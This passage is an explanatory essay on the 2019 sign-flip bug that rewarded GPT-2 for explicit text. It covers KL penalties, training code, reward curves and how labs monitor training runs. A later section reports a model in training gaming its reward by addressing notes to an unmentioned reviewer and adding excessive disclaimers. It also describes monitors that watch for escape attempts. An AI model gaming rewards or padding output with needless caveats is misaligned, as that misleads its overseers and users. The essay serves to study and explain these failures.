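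Their agent exploited a reward that was flawed but not reversed, and it had ten times as many tokens to work with as GPT-2 did. Their result is still good evidence that 10 nats can be enough to change the subject completely.

If the reference model gives each token in a particular 24-token continuation a probability of one in seven, a model that always writes that continuation has a KL divergence of about 47 nats from the reference. The published target was 10 nats, so at that target the faulty model would have had to produce varied explicit text. Dymetman warns that a very small β can make a policy repeat a handful of outputs, which happened in his test with a tiny model that could write only 27 different sequences. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not describe how varied the explicit text was.

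Explicit text also had to appear in the policy's own samples, because PPO learns only from what the policy writes and cannot reinforce a kind of text that never appears. If 1% of the reference model's continuations were explicit, the first batch of 1,024 would have contained about ten. If the rate were one in 22,000, a single example would have taken about 21 batches to appear on average. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says the model learned "quickly", which fits the higher rate better.

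One setting worked against explicit text. For the style tasks, the team sharpened the reference model with a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens rarer. A token that was 50 times less likely than another became about 270 times less likely. This would have made explicit turns after innocent excerpts rarer than in the unsharpened model, so the penalty for producing them would have been larger.

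### Sexual content in the training novels

All of these estimates depend on how often the reference model wrote explicit text, a number nobody has published. The novels in BookCorpus are the best available clue. Bandy and Vincent counted the files in each genre folder and compared the shares with all the books publicly listed on Smashwords in April 2021:

| Genre | Share of BookCorpus | Share of Smashwords listings |
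|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| New adult | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Young adult | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Thriller | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Mystery | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Vampires | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Horror | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Romance was the largest genre by a wide margin, with 2,880 files. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct, and many appeared in more than one genre folder, so romance's share of the distinct books could be somewhat higher or lower. A model trained on the files would have processed some of the novels up to five times.

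Bandy and Vincent suggest that romance is overrepresented in BookCorpus because self-published authors find "kinky" romance especially profitable. The collectors of BookCorpus took only free books of more than 20,000 words, which would have favored full-length novels.

Romance is an imperfect measure of explicit content, since many romance novels contain no sex scenes and some novels in other genres do. Books sold as erotica were probably absent from BookCorpus, because Smashwords hides them from its listings unless a visitor changes a setting, and the researchers who collected the corpus did not mention changing it. If so, most of the explicit writing that GPT-2 learned from these novels came from love stories, where it appears among ordinary scenes of conversation, travel and work. This may have made it easier for the policy to move from an innocent excerpt to an explicit continuation in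 a sentence or two.

The worked example assumes 1%, which is close to the 1.3% of BookCorpus sentences that contained a listed obscenity. But that count is a poor measure of how common sex scenes are, because a sex scene need not contain any word on the list.

The reward model's training data gives another reason to think that explicit text was fairly common, at least if all the labels were for text from the reference model. The 5,000 comparisons in the main sentiment experiment covered 20,000 continuations. If 1% were explicit, the reward model would have had about 200 examples from which to learn that labelers rejected explicit text. At one in 22,000, it would probably have had one example or none, and so no basis for scoring explicit text lower than a quarrel or a funeral. With offline labels, then, explicit text had to be common enough for labelers to see it many times, which is a stricter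 requirement than the one set by the KL budget. Online collection relaxes this requirement, because labelers would have seen and rejected more explicit text as soon as the policy began to write more of it. Each retrained reward model would then have scored it lower, and the reversed sign would have turned each lower score into a larger reward.

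## What the published samples and code add

Ziegler and colleagues released no text from the faulty model, but they did release a working version of the training code, some of the human labels, and samples from runs without a KL penalty. The samples support their remark that a reversed reward usually produces incoherent text. The code shows at which steps a flipped sign would have produced fluent explicit text and at which it would have produced gibberish.

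### Samples from training without a KL penalty

The samples come from the tests that used an automatic sentiment classifier's score. The team trained one policy on that score alone and another on the score plus an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. For each policy they printed two continuations of three excerpts from novels.

All six continuations from the policy without the bonus read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", whether the excerpt was about a woman in love or an aircraft that had exploded. The policy with the bonus varied its words a little more, but all six of its continuations contain "Love this ride". Both policies averaged about +8.0 on the classifier's scale, which means the classifier rated the text 99.97% likely to be positive.

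These runs used the correct sign for the score but had no penalty, so they don't reproduce any of the sign errors the bug could have caused. They are still the closest published evidence. A reversed penalty should do at least as much damage as a missing one, because it rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary prose.

The failure of the entropy bonus also shows which part of the KL penalty keeps text readable. The KL divergence is the sum of two terms:

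$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;=\; -H(\pi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-\ln \rho(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is. Penalizing the divergence therefore rewards both variety and text that is probable under the reference model. The entropy bonus rewarded only variety, and the output was still gibberish. So in the faulty run, the comparison with the novel-writing reference model kept the explicit text grammatical.

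The same appendix contains 24 continuations of fiction by the untuned models. None is explicit, even after an excerpt in which a woman lays her hand on a man's bare back. If 12% of such continuations were explicit, a sample of 24 would contain none only about one time in 20. The true rate was therefore probably below 12%, though the sample covers only nine excerpts. This is consistent with the 1% assumed in the worked example above.

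### Where a sign could change in the released code

OpenAI's public repository, lm-human-preferences, contains programs for training a reward model on labels and for tuning a policy against it. According to the README, reproduced on the *lm-human-preferences* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and left out the code for generating labels. The repository covers only offline data collection. The last change that Ecosyste.ms recorded was in July 2023. The repository does not contain the faulty refactor, so readers cannot determine from it what went wrong.

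It does show the steps that turn a reward model's score into a training signal. Hugging Face documented them in its 2023 article, and they make it possible to work out what a changed sign would do at each point:

| Step in the code | Sign changes just before the step | Sign changes just after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 | Exactly reversed scores | Exactly reversed scores |
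| Replace the score with −1 if the continuation has no full stop in the right place | Unfinished text still gets −1 | Unfinished text gets +1 |
| Combine the score with the KL penalty | −r − β·KL: fluent text that labelers rejected | −r + β·KL: gibberish |
| Rescale the combined rewards in each batch | −r + β·KL: gibberish | −r + β·KL: gibberish |

Both rescaling steps divide by a standard deviation, which is always positive, so they neither cause a sign error nor hide one.

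A sign error inside the reward model might have been harmless. If a refactor had put a stray minus sign on the network's output while the reward model was training, training would have adjusted the network to compensate, and the output would still have been high for the labelers' choices. For the policy to receive reversed scores, the error had to either affect the scores only after the reward model had trained or affect the reward model's loss.

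The rule about full stops gives weak evidence of where the error occurred. In the invented example with β at 0.5, suppose that half the reference model's continuations lack a full stop in the right place. If the sign changed after the program had assigned the −1, about a fifth of the reversed optimum would be unfinished text, nearly all of it not explicit. If the sign changed earlier, 97% of the reversed optimum would be explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues reported only explicit text, which fits the earlier position better. With β at 0.25, however, unfinished text would practically disappear in both cases.

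The combining step works token by token. For each token, the program takes the difference between the policy's log probability and the reference model's, and multiplies it by β. This is the token's share of the penalty. The reward model's score arrives only once, at the last token. Hugging Face illustrated this with the word "usually" continued by a comma, "he" and "would", and a score of 0.4. With β at 0.15, the four sign combinations give these rewards:

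| Token | Change in log probability | Intended | Score reversed | Penalty reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.33 | +0.050 | +0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| he | −0.04 | +0.006 | +0.006 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| would | +0.64 | +0.305 | −0.495 | +0.495 | −0.305 |
| Total | +0.26 | +0.361 | −0.439 | +0.439 | −0.361 |

When only the score changes sign, every token except the last gets the same reward as in a run without the bug. In a 24-token continuation, that is 23 tokens. The reversed score still affects early tokens, because the program gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones when evaluating each token.

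The released labels could also help estimate how often the reference model produced explicit text. They include the 5,000 offline comparisons for the sentiment task, but nobody appears to have published a count of the explicit continuations among them.

### The rule that adjusts β

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues let the program change β after every batch according to this rule:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \min\!\left(0.2,\;\max\!\left(-0.2,\;\frac{k}{k^{*}} - 1\right)\right)$$

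Here k is the latest measured KL divergence and k* is the target. The error e is their difference as a fraction of the target, limited to ±0.2. With a target of 10 nats, a reading of 9.5 gives an error of −0.05, so β falls by 0.5%. Any reading above 12 gives the maximum error, and β rises by 2%.

With a working penalty, the rule holds the divergence near the target. Reversing the score doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't use the score. The faulty policy would have moved toward explicit text until its divergence reached the target, then stayed near it.

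With a reversed penalty, each correction to β pushes the divergence further from its target. At the start of training, the divergence is zero and β shrinks, which weakens the bonus for strange text. That would not have saved the run, because the gibberish samples show that the score alone can drive a policy far from English when nothing restrains it. Once the divergence passed the target, β would have grown by 2% per batch. After 350 batches of growth, less than a fifth of the run, it would have been about a thousand times larger. If β had started growing from 0.15, each additional nat of divergence would then have added as much to the reward as 150 standard deviations of the reward model's score.

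A run of 2 million episodes has about 1,950 batches, so growth of 2% per batch would multiply β by roughly 6 × 10¹⁶. Because the program rescales the rewards in each batch, the spread of the rewards reaching the policy would have stayed moderate, but the score would have had almost no effect on them.

The rule also cannot make a negative β positive, because each update multiplies β by a number between 0.98 and 1.02. The fluent text at the end of the faulty run is therefore good evidence that the penalty had the correct sign throughout, whether or not the program was adjusting β.

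Hugging Face lists a starting β of 0.15 and a KL target of 6 nats for both style tasks, while Ziegler and colleagues reported a target of 10 nats for sentiment. With the lower target, the bug would push the policy less far from the reference model. For the policy to write only explicit text at 6 nats, the reference model would need to produce it in about one of every 400 samples, compared with one in 22,000 at 10 nats. Nobody has published the target for the faulty run.

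### The 2023 reproduction

Hugging Face's article compares OpenAI's training program with a version rebuilt in PyTorch, a newer framework. The two programs' learning curves were nearly identical on the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks. The GitHub user vwxyzjn published the comparison in *lm-human-preference-details*, using the model with 124 million parameters and ten random seeds per task. The match shows that the released code trains a policy as intended, at least at that size.

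The comparison wasn't exact because some of OpenAI's data had disappeared. In the Hugging Face forum post *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, shuyuthriving asked for the missing files of book passages and Reddit posts. The reproduction used similar public datasets instead. OpenAI's code was also hard to run because it needed eight graphics processors of one particular kind, which only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour.

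The reproduction did not recover the summarizing results. The reward rose during training, but unlike the policy Ziegler and colleagues had described, this one did not learn to copy whole sentences, and its samples looked overfitted. One such run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, and Hugging Face did not pursue the summarizing tasks further.

The most instructive discrepancy was in how the two programs' frameworks implement Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into parameter changes, and it was unrelated to signs. The frameworks place a tiny constant differently in the formula. With PyTorch's version, the first updates moved the policy about six times as far as with the other version, measured by KL divergence. On a larger GPT-2, one sentiment run reached a KL divergence of 17.5 nats, almost three times the target.

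The Adam discrepancy makes sign errors harder to diagnose. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert says that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, but the value alone doesn't identify the bug. Although the true divergence is never negative, an estimate from samples can be. Hugging Face suspected that overly large early updates might cause negative estimates, so a programmer who sees one can't conclude that the code reverses a subtraction.

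The reproduction tested only the correct signs and offline labels, so it confirms how the program behaves without the bug but adds nothing to the 2019 paragraph's account of the faulty run.

### Sign slips in print

The reward model's loss in the 2019 paper is missing a minus sign, which shows how easily signs go wrong even in documents that explain this method. A program that minimized the printed formula would lower the scores of the labelers' choices, and it would never reach a minimum because the formula has no lower limit. If the chosen continuation scores −2 and the other three score 0, the formula gives −3.1, and if the chosen one scores −10, it gives −11.1. The reward for the policy, printed just below the loss, has the correct signs. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations 88% of the time, so the error was evidently in the text and not in the program.

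Hugging Face's article contains a slip in the penalty. It defines a "non-score reward" as β times the KL term and then adds it to the score, which would pay the policy for drifting. The sample logs that vwxyzjn published make it possible to check what the programs computed. Subtracting the printed total from the score and dividing by the divergence gives the value of β:

| Program | Task | Score | KL in nats | Printed total | Implied β |
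|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | Sentiment | 1.86 | 7.88 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's code | Sentiment | 2.20 | 11.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's code | Descriptiveness | 3.29 | 11.87 | 1.51 | 0.15 |
| Reproduction | Sentiment | 2.79 | 5.46 | 1.89 | 0.16 |
| Reproduction | Descriptiveness | 4.89 | 10.19 | 1.09 | 0.37 |

Every implied β is positive, so both programs subtracted the penalty in these totals. The samples are readable English, which a reversed penalty would not have allowed. In the reproduction, β had moved away from its starting value of 0.15, as expected from the adjustment rule. In the logs from OpenAI's code, β is always exactly 0.15, so that program may compute its printed totals with the starting value.

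The current *PPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's training library also defines a "non-score reward" as β times the KL divergence, but the library subtracts it from the score. The formula is correct, but the name could mislead programmers, who would normally add a reward. Someone who combined this definition with the addition in the 2023 article would train on r + β·KL.

The library allows a similar sign error in the setting that replaced the fixed reward of −1. It subtracts a penalty, entered as a positive number, from the score of any text that doesn't finish properly. According to the documented formula, a user who remembered the 2019 setting and entered −1 would reward unfinished text.

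### How current libraries set the KL weight

Some current software still includes the 2019 rule. The training library verl offers a fixed or an adaptive weight, and its code for the adaptive one cites the 2019 paper and clips the error at the same ±0.2. PyTorch includes the rule in its reinforcement learning library and credits both the paper and OpenAI's code. It also explains in words that the weight falls when the KL divergence is below the target and rises when it is above. A reader can check the sign of an implementation more easily against that description than against a formula.

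Fixed penalty weights are now more common. Swift, another training library, uses 0.05 by default. Lambert reports the same value for open-instruct, a public training codebase, and notes that Hugging Face deleted its adaptive rule when it rewrote its library. With a fixed weight, a reversed penalty would still reward improbable text, but the reward per nat would not grow during training.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty toward a reference model. Lambert's examples from 2026 include GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi models. He attributes the shift partly to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, because a model is less likely to exploit them than a learned reward model's scores. If someone reversed the sign of such a reward, any wrong answer would earn the highest reward, and no term in the reward would favor fluent wrong answers over gibberish.

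## Why the run was not stopped overnight

The program recorded measurements of GPT-2's progress during training, and in an online run the labelers were also reading its output. Either could have exposed the bug before the run ended. But the authors were asleep, so apparently nobody who could stop the run was watching, and "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" mentions no rule that would have stopped it automatically.

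### What the labelers' choices would have shown

The labelers' choices could have revealed the bug only if the run was online, and "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" does not state whether it was. In online runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected validation comparisons at a constant rate, each with two continuations from the policy and two from the reference model, and measured how often labelers picked one of the policy's. A policy that had learned nothing would win about half the time, but one that wrote only explicit text should have lost nearly every comparison, because the reference model usually offered two acceptable alternatives.

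A handful of comparisons would have been enough to detect the problem, because a policy no different from the reference model would lose ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. Labels typically came back in about 30 minutes, so the first bad results would have arrived about that long after the policy began producing explicit text. If labelers were still grading text from 1 to 10, the average grade would also have dropped sharply.

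Scale AI's quality checks would not have helped. The company mixed in benchmark comparisons on which several trusted labelers had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. These benchmarks used text from the reference model, so they tested the labelers, not the policy. Labelers in the faulty run could probably have told the benchmarks from the real comparisons at a glance, since the benchmarks were mostly ordinary fiction.

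Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged that they often discovered drops in data quality only after a run had finished, or long afterward. They were therefore probably not watching the policy's win rate closely either.

Bugs in the online system were also slow to find, and the team could often find them only by switching briefly to offline data collection. The sign flip would have been especially hard to trace. If the error was in the code that passed scores to the policy, each part would have passed a test on its own, because the labelers would have chosen correctly, the reward model would have learned their choices, and PPO would have raised the reward it received.

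### What the reward curve would have shown

Researchers commonly follow a training run by plotting the average reward, which should rise. In the faulty run, the direction of the curve would have depended on whether the program reversed the sign before or after it logged the value. The invented example used earlier, with neutral, cheerful and explicit text and β at 0.5, gives these averages for the logged score:

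| Run | Average score at the start | Average score at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | +0.26 | +0.76 |
| Sign reversed before logging | −0.26 | +3.90 |
| Sign reversed after logging | +0.26 | −3.90 |

If the program reversed the sign before logging the score, the reward curve would have looked better than a correct run's. A researcher who knew the usual range might have been suspicious, but people rarely look for bugs when the reward is going up. If the program logged the score first, the curve would have fallen steadily, and anyone who glanced at it would have known something was wrong.

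Other curves would probably have looked normal. The *Regression Report*, a page of training curves for OpenAI's released code, plots the reward model's score, the KL divergence and the average return separately. The return is based on the reward that PPO trains on, so it would have risen unless the error was in the PPO update. If the run had a KL target, the divergence would have stayed near it. The faulty code may have logged different quantities.

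Reading the model's output was the surest check. The released program prints sample continuations next to their scores. If the faulty version did the same, a few explicit passages in a row would have revealed the problem, whether the training curve was rising or falling.

### Toyota's cord and the labelers

The Andon cord that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* proposed for labelers takes its name from the andon, a signboard that shows where on an assembly line a problem has occurred. In Toyota's description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices something abnormal pulls an overhead rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on the board and calls the supervisor. The line keeps moving until the next fixed position, then stops, and work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem.

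Pulling the cord also calls for help. According to a reader's comment on Toyota UK's *Andon*, which quotes the company's Kentucky factory, the line stops only if the team leader who answers can't solve the problem.

A way for labelers to stop training would have shortened the faulty run but not prevented it, because they could not object to explicit text until the policy had written some. The labeling software also recorded only their choices, so they could not use it to report a problem.

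Labelers would also have needed to know when to stop training. Their instructions mentioned explicit content, so they had reason to expect some. If 1% of the reference model's continuations were explicit, about 4% of comparisons early in a healthy run would include at least one. At the estimated rate of 2,000 comparisons an hour, that is about 80 an hour, and stopping training for each one would make the system useless. Two or more explicit continuations would appear in the same comparison only about once an hour, and four almost never. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because explicit continuations cluster after love scenes, but a rule to stop only when all four were explicit would still have separated the faulty run from a healthy one.

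In other tasks, labelers expect to see offensive text. In Ziegler's later project at Redwood Research, for example, labelers had to judge which passages described injuries, so they could not treat a disturbing passage as a sign of a fault.

Speed was another obstacle, because a labeler in a hurry might well reject an explicit passage, as instructed, and move on without reporting it. OpenAI wrote that labelers "want to work as quickly as possible", and those judging summaries had probably taken shortcuts. OpenAI did not publish how the labelers were paid, so it is unclear whether they would have lost money by stopping to report a problem.

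Workers also have to believe that someone wants them to pull the cord. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a 2007 BBC report that workers at one Toyota plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford pulled it about twice. Scale's freelancers were in a weaker position than either group because they worked for another company, through software, and Scale could drop them for poor results.

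At night, a labeler's warning would also have had to wake a researcher or pause the program until morning. Pausing for a false alarm would have delayed training by at most a night. The online program already paused whenever it had fewer labels than its schedule required, so the run would have stopped if every labeler had refused to continue. One labeler's refusal would probably not have stopped it, since others could have supplied the missing labels.

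An automatic rule, such as pausing the run whenever the policy won fewer than 10 of its last 50 validation comparisons, would have avoided most of these difficulties. As long as labelers kept choosing as instructed, the faulty policy would have triggered the pause as soon as enough labels came back. A policy that had learned nothing would trigger it by chance in only about one of every 350,000 such checks.

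Both the cord and the automatic rule depend on labelers judging the policy's text while it trains. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommends batched collection instead, and the team planned to switch to it. In this method, labelers judge a batch of samples, the reward model trains on their choices and then stays fixed while the policy trains, and the cycle repeats with samples from the new policy. This makes bugs easier to isolate, but a reversed sign could still go unnoticed for a whole round of policy training, because labelers could report the problem only after they received the next batch.

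### How laboratories watch training runs now

By 2026, leading laboratories relied mainly on automated monitors to watch training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

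If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 2019 run had no one who was required to respond and no default of stopping when the answer was unclear.

However, the monitoring would probably not have caught the 2019 bug. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools, such as running code, and the monitors mainly check for security violations. The 2019 model continued stories without using tools, and writing obscene fiction is not a security violation.

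Outsiders also have few ways to check how laboratories apply such rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

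Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checks for faulty rewards more directly. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company reviews its training environments (tasks with their own scoring) before a run for rewards that a model could exploit and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. A reversed sign is such a mismatch, because the reward favors the opposite of what the prompt asks for. Anthropic also monitors episodes during training. In a test on known ways of cheating, this monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe.

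A review before training cannot catch a mistake that a programmer introduces later, as may have happened in 2019. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company dealt with this problem. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the underlying software and required rewards to follow an agreed specification. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and each one had to pass review again after repair before being used in a new run.

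Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Like Toyota's cord, monitoring software achieves little if the person who receives the warning ignores it. In its riskier training environments, Anthropic uses a classifier to watch for attempts to break out. The version it built for evaluations blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. This stops only that task, and the run continues.

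Neither company's account of its safeguards includes the 2019 proposal to let labelers or raters halt a run. Staff have the authority to stop a run, and automated systems raise most of the alarms. Some laboratory may let its raters stop training without having said so publicly.

A faulty reward can last for some time even with monitoring, as two cases at Anthropic show. In February 2026, the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments. As in 2019, training had reinforced the wrong behavior, but this time people noticed during the run.

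The other case was a programming error that went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the code that calculates its reward, because rewarding or punishing the reasoning could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, an error gave the reward code access to the reasoning. The same error had already affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later traced accidental training on reasoning to several misconfigurations in its software. The 2019 bug was visible in the model's explicit stories, but this error might have left no visible trace in the model's answers, so a rater with the power to stop the run could have read them all night without noticing a problem.

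## Experiments that reverse or corrupt a reward on purpose

Nobody appears to have published a deliberate repeat of the 2019 mistake, but programmers have trained GPT-2 to write unhappy text by rewarding negative sentiment and keeping the KL penalty. Their models wrote mostly readable prose with the opposite mood, as the formula for the reversed policy predicts, so the fluency of the 2019 output was to be expected. The explicit content is harder to explain by experiment, because it depended on a rule that human labelers followed, and the later sentiment experiments used automatic scores with no such rule.

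### Reversing a sentiment score

The closest demonstration comes from TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's library for training language models. An early introduction on GitHub, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, credits the 2019 paper as the basis for the library's PPO code.

One of the library's example programs, gpt2-sentiment-control, trains a single policy to write good or bad film reviews on request. The policy starts as a small GPT-2 that has already trained on reviews from the film site IMDB. The program puts the word "negative", "neutral" or "positive" in brackets before the opening words of a review, and the policy continues from there. A separate network, which had learned to tell favorable reviews from hostile ones, scores the result. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-ctrl* describes a model that trained this way for 200 steps on 256 reviews each,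 or 51,200 in all, and prints a few of its continuations:

| Opening words | Continuation when asked for negative | Reward | Continuation when asked for positive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I watched this movie when | it was released and was awful | +3.13 | I was younger it was wonderful | +4.23 |
| I can remember seeing this | movie in 2008, and I was so disappointed | +3.43 | movie, and it is one of my favorite movies | +4.17 |
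| This 1970 hit film has | little resonance. This movie is bad | +4.24 | the best formula for comedy | +4.21 |

Hugging Face did not print the reward formula beside these samples, but hostile reviews received high rewards, so the program must have reversed the sentiment score whenever the prompt asked for a negative review. The same network, classifier and training run handled both signs, which makes the comparison better than one between two separate runs. The rewards were about equally high for both. The prose had flaws under every instruction. One neutral review contained the string "Rocket power.783287", and one positive review broke down into misspellings. The page shows only three openings, too few to tell whether hostile reviews were slightly less fluent than cheerful ones.

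Romero's *GPT2-IMDB-neg (LM + RL)* changed the library's positive-review experiment to produce only negative reviews, which is closer to a plain sign flip. Training lasted 100 steps, or 25,600 samples. Three published continuations scored between +1.4 and +2.7 for positive sentiment before training and between −3.3 and −4.5 afterwards. Two of them are grammatical as far as they go, but the third contains the ungrammatical phrase "other chains have going to get this disaster".

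The speed of that change supports the remark in the 2019 paper that its model learned "quickly". Romero's 25,600 samples equal 25 batches in the 2019 program, a little over 1% of a full run. The comparison is loose because the 2019 model was probably larger, and hostile film reviews are much easier to find than explicit scenes in ordinary fiction.

*trlx exploratory analysis*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a small GPT-2 trained to write negative reviews with the trlX training library, and examines the network's internals. After the words "This movie was really", the starting model gave "bad" 0.91 times the probability of "good". The trained model gave "bad" 7.5 times the probability of "good". If these were the only two words available, the change would have added 0.37 nats to the KL divergence. By comparison, a policy that wrote only sexually explicit text would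 need 4.6 nats if the reference model wrote such text 1% of the time.

Reversing a mood also required little change to the network. By default, trlX adjusts only the last two of the small GPT-2's twelve layers. When EleutherAI copied the activity of two components from the trained model into the starting model, it also preferred "bad". EleutherAI tested this on only one sentence, so the result may not generalize. EleutherAI's post notes that models trained without the KL penalty often produce gibberish that satisfies the reward model, which is consistent with the samples that Ziegler and colleagues published.

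In these examples the penalty did not constrain the policy especially tightly. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, the tutorial for the unreversed version, starts β at 0.2 and sets a KL target of 6 nats, taking most of its settings from the 2019 paper. According to the tutorial, the divergence had probably not reached its target by the end, and a higher starting β would have helped, so the policy had evidently moved too far from the reference model. Sixteen sample reviews still averaged only 1.69 for positive sentiment, up from 0.16.

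The tutorial also shows why reversing a sentiment reward favors hostile reviews. Its classifier gives each text a positive score and a negative score, which are nearly opposite. For "this movie was really bad!!" they are −2.73 and +2.34. Rewarding the negative score, as EleutherAI did, is therefore almost the same as reversing the sign of the positive score.

Because of the rule against explicit text, the 2019 labelers' choices did not form a single scale from sad to happy, so the lowest scores could go to text that was not sad. Film-review experiments could not have produced that kind of surprise. They are good evidence that a reversed score with a working penalty gives fluent text, but they don't show which kind of bad text a reward model trained on human choices will favor.

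Reversals also work outside language: a drug-discovery group that reversed the toxicity term in its molecule-design software got harmful candidates.

### What modern reward models score lowest

Reversing a reward would move the policy toward the texts that the reward model scores lowest, among those the starting model might plausibly write. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues searched for those texts directly. They tested ten public reward models that ranked well on the RewardBench leaderboard and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Their main test question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

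The highest-scoring answers were what one might expect, but the lowest differed sharply between models, even when the same developer had trained them. The table compares two models from one developer. The distances are in standard deviations from each model's average score, calculated from the published means and variances:

| Reward model | Highest answer | Distance above average | Lowest answers | Distance below average |
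|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | "LOVE" | 7.0 | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs | 3.1 |
| Built on Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | "freedom" | 6.3 | Fragments of program code, "homosexuals", "jihadists" | 2.9 |

Christian and colleagues suggest that the Gemma-based model's scores reflect training to avoid harm, while the Llama-based model's scores reflect training to be helpful, since a stray piece of code is a useless answer. By this reasoning, the outcome of a sign flip like the one in 2019 depends on what the raters were told to reject. Two teams could make the same error, and one could get violent text while the other got broken code.

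The KL penalty would change this considerably. Christian and colleagues also searched for low-scoring answers of several tokens by repeatedly swapping tokens to lower the score. For the Gemma-based model, the lowest-scoring three-token answer was a string of code fragments that scored −12.6, while the lowest-scoring single word scored −9.6. With β at 0.5 on that scale, the reversed formula would make the string about 370 times more likely relative to the word than it was before training. But if the starting model gave each token a probability of one in a million, the string would begin a trillion times less likely than the word, so it would remain far less likely after training.

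Without a penalty, training on the reversed reward would favor the string with the lowest score, so the published lists of worst answers are a guide to what unrestrained training would produce. Predicting what a penalized policy would write also requires each answer's probability under the starting model. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the scores would interact with a KL constraint.

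Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a reversed reward favors whatever people think is worst. They compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.29. It was 0.19 for the hundred items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the hundred they ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it much higher.

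Part of the reason may be that developers usually ask raters which response is better and seldom which is worse. Christian and colleagues think this may make reward models better at distinguishing good text from excellent text than bad text from terrible text. In the table, the best answers are more than twice as far from the average as the worst ones, which fits that explanation. The 2019 labelers also picked only the best of four continuations. If Christian and colleagues are right, a reversed sign would push the policy to the end of the scale that the labels describe least precisely.

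However, the 2019 rule against explicit text would have extended the lower end of the scale, as in the earlier worked example. Nobody has published the distribution of scores from the 2019 reward model, so it is unclear which effect was stronger.

Sexual content still scores badly with modern reward models. EloEverything's users ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th among roughly 7,500 items, while the ten models ranked it 5,913th on average. The models ranked "Black people" 6,591st, compared with about 203rd among users. Christian and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to harmlessness training, which can give a low score to a term that often appears in rejected examples. The site's users are not a representative sample, and some may not have answered seriously, but the gaps are large. A policy trained on the negative of these scores might therefore favor text about sex, for much the same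 reason as the 2019 model did, as well as some innocent words.

Reversing a reward is also different from asking for the opposite. When the question changed to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", reward models gave high scores to fitting answers such as "despair" and low scores to code fragments, which had also scored low when the question asked for the best thing. A policy trained on the negative score would therefore answer both questions badly.

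The starting language model also influences the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 with Gemma 2 on the same question and finds that the language models themselves split between "Freedom" and "Love". The 2019 reward model began as a copy of the reference model, so it may also have inherited preferences from the novels rather than the labelers. Nobody can measure this without the original network.

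### Emergent misalignment

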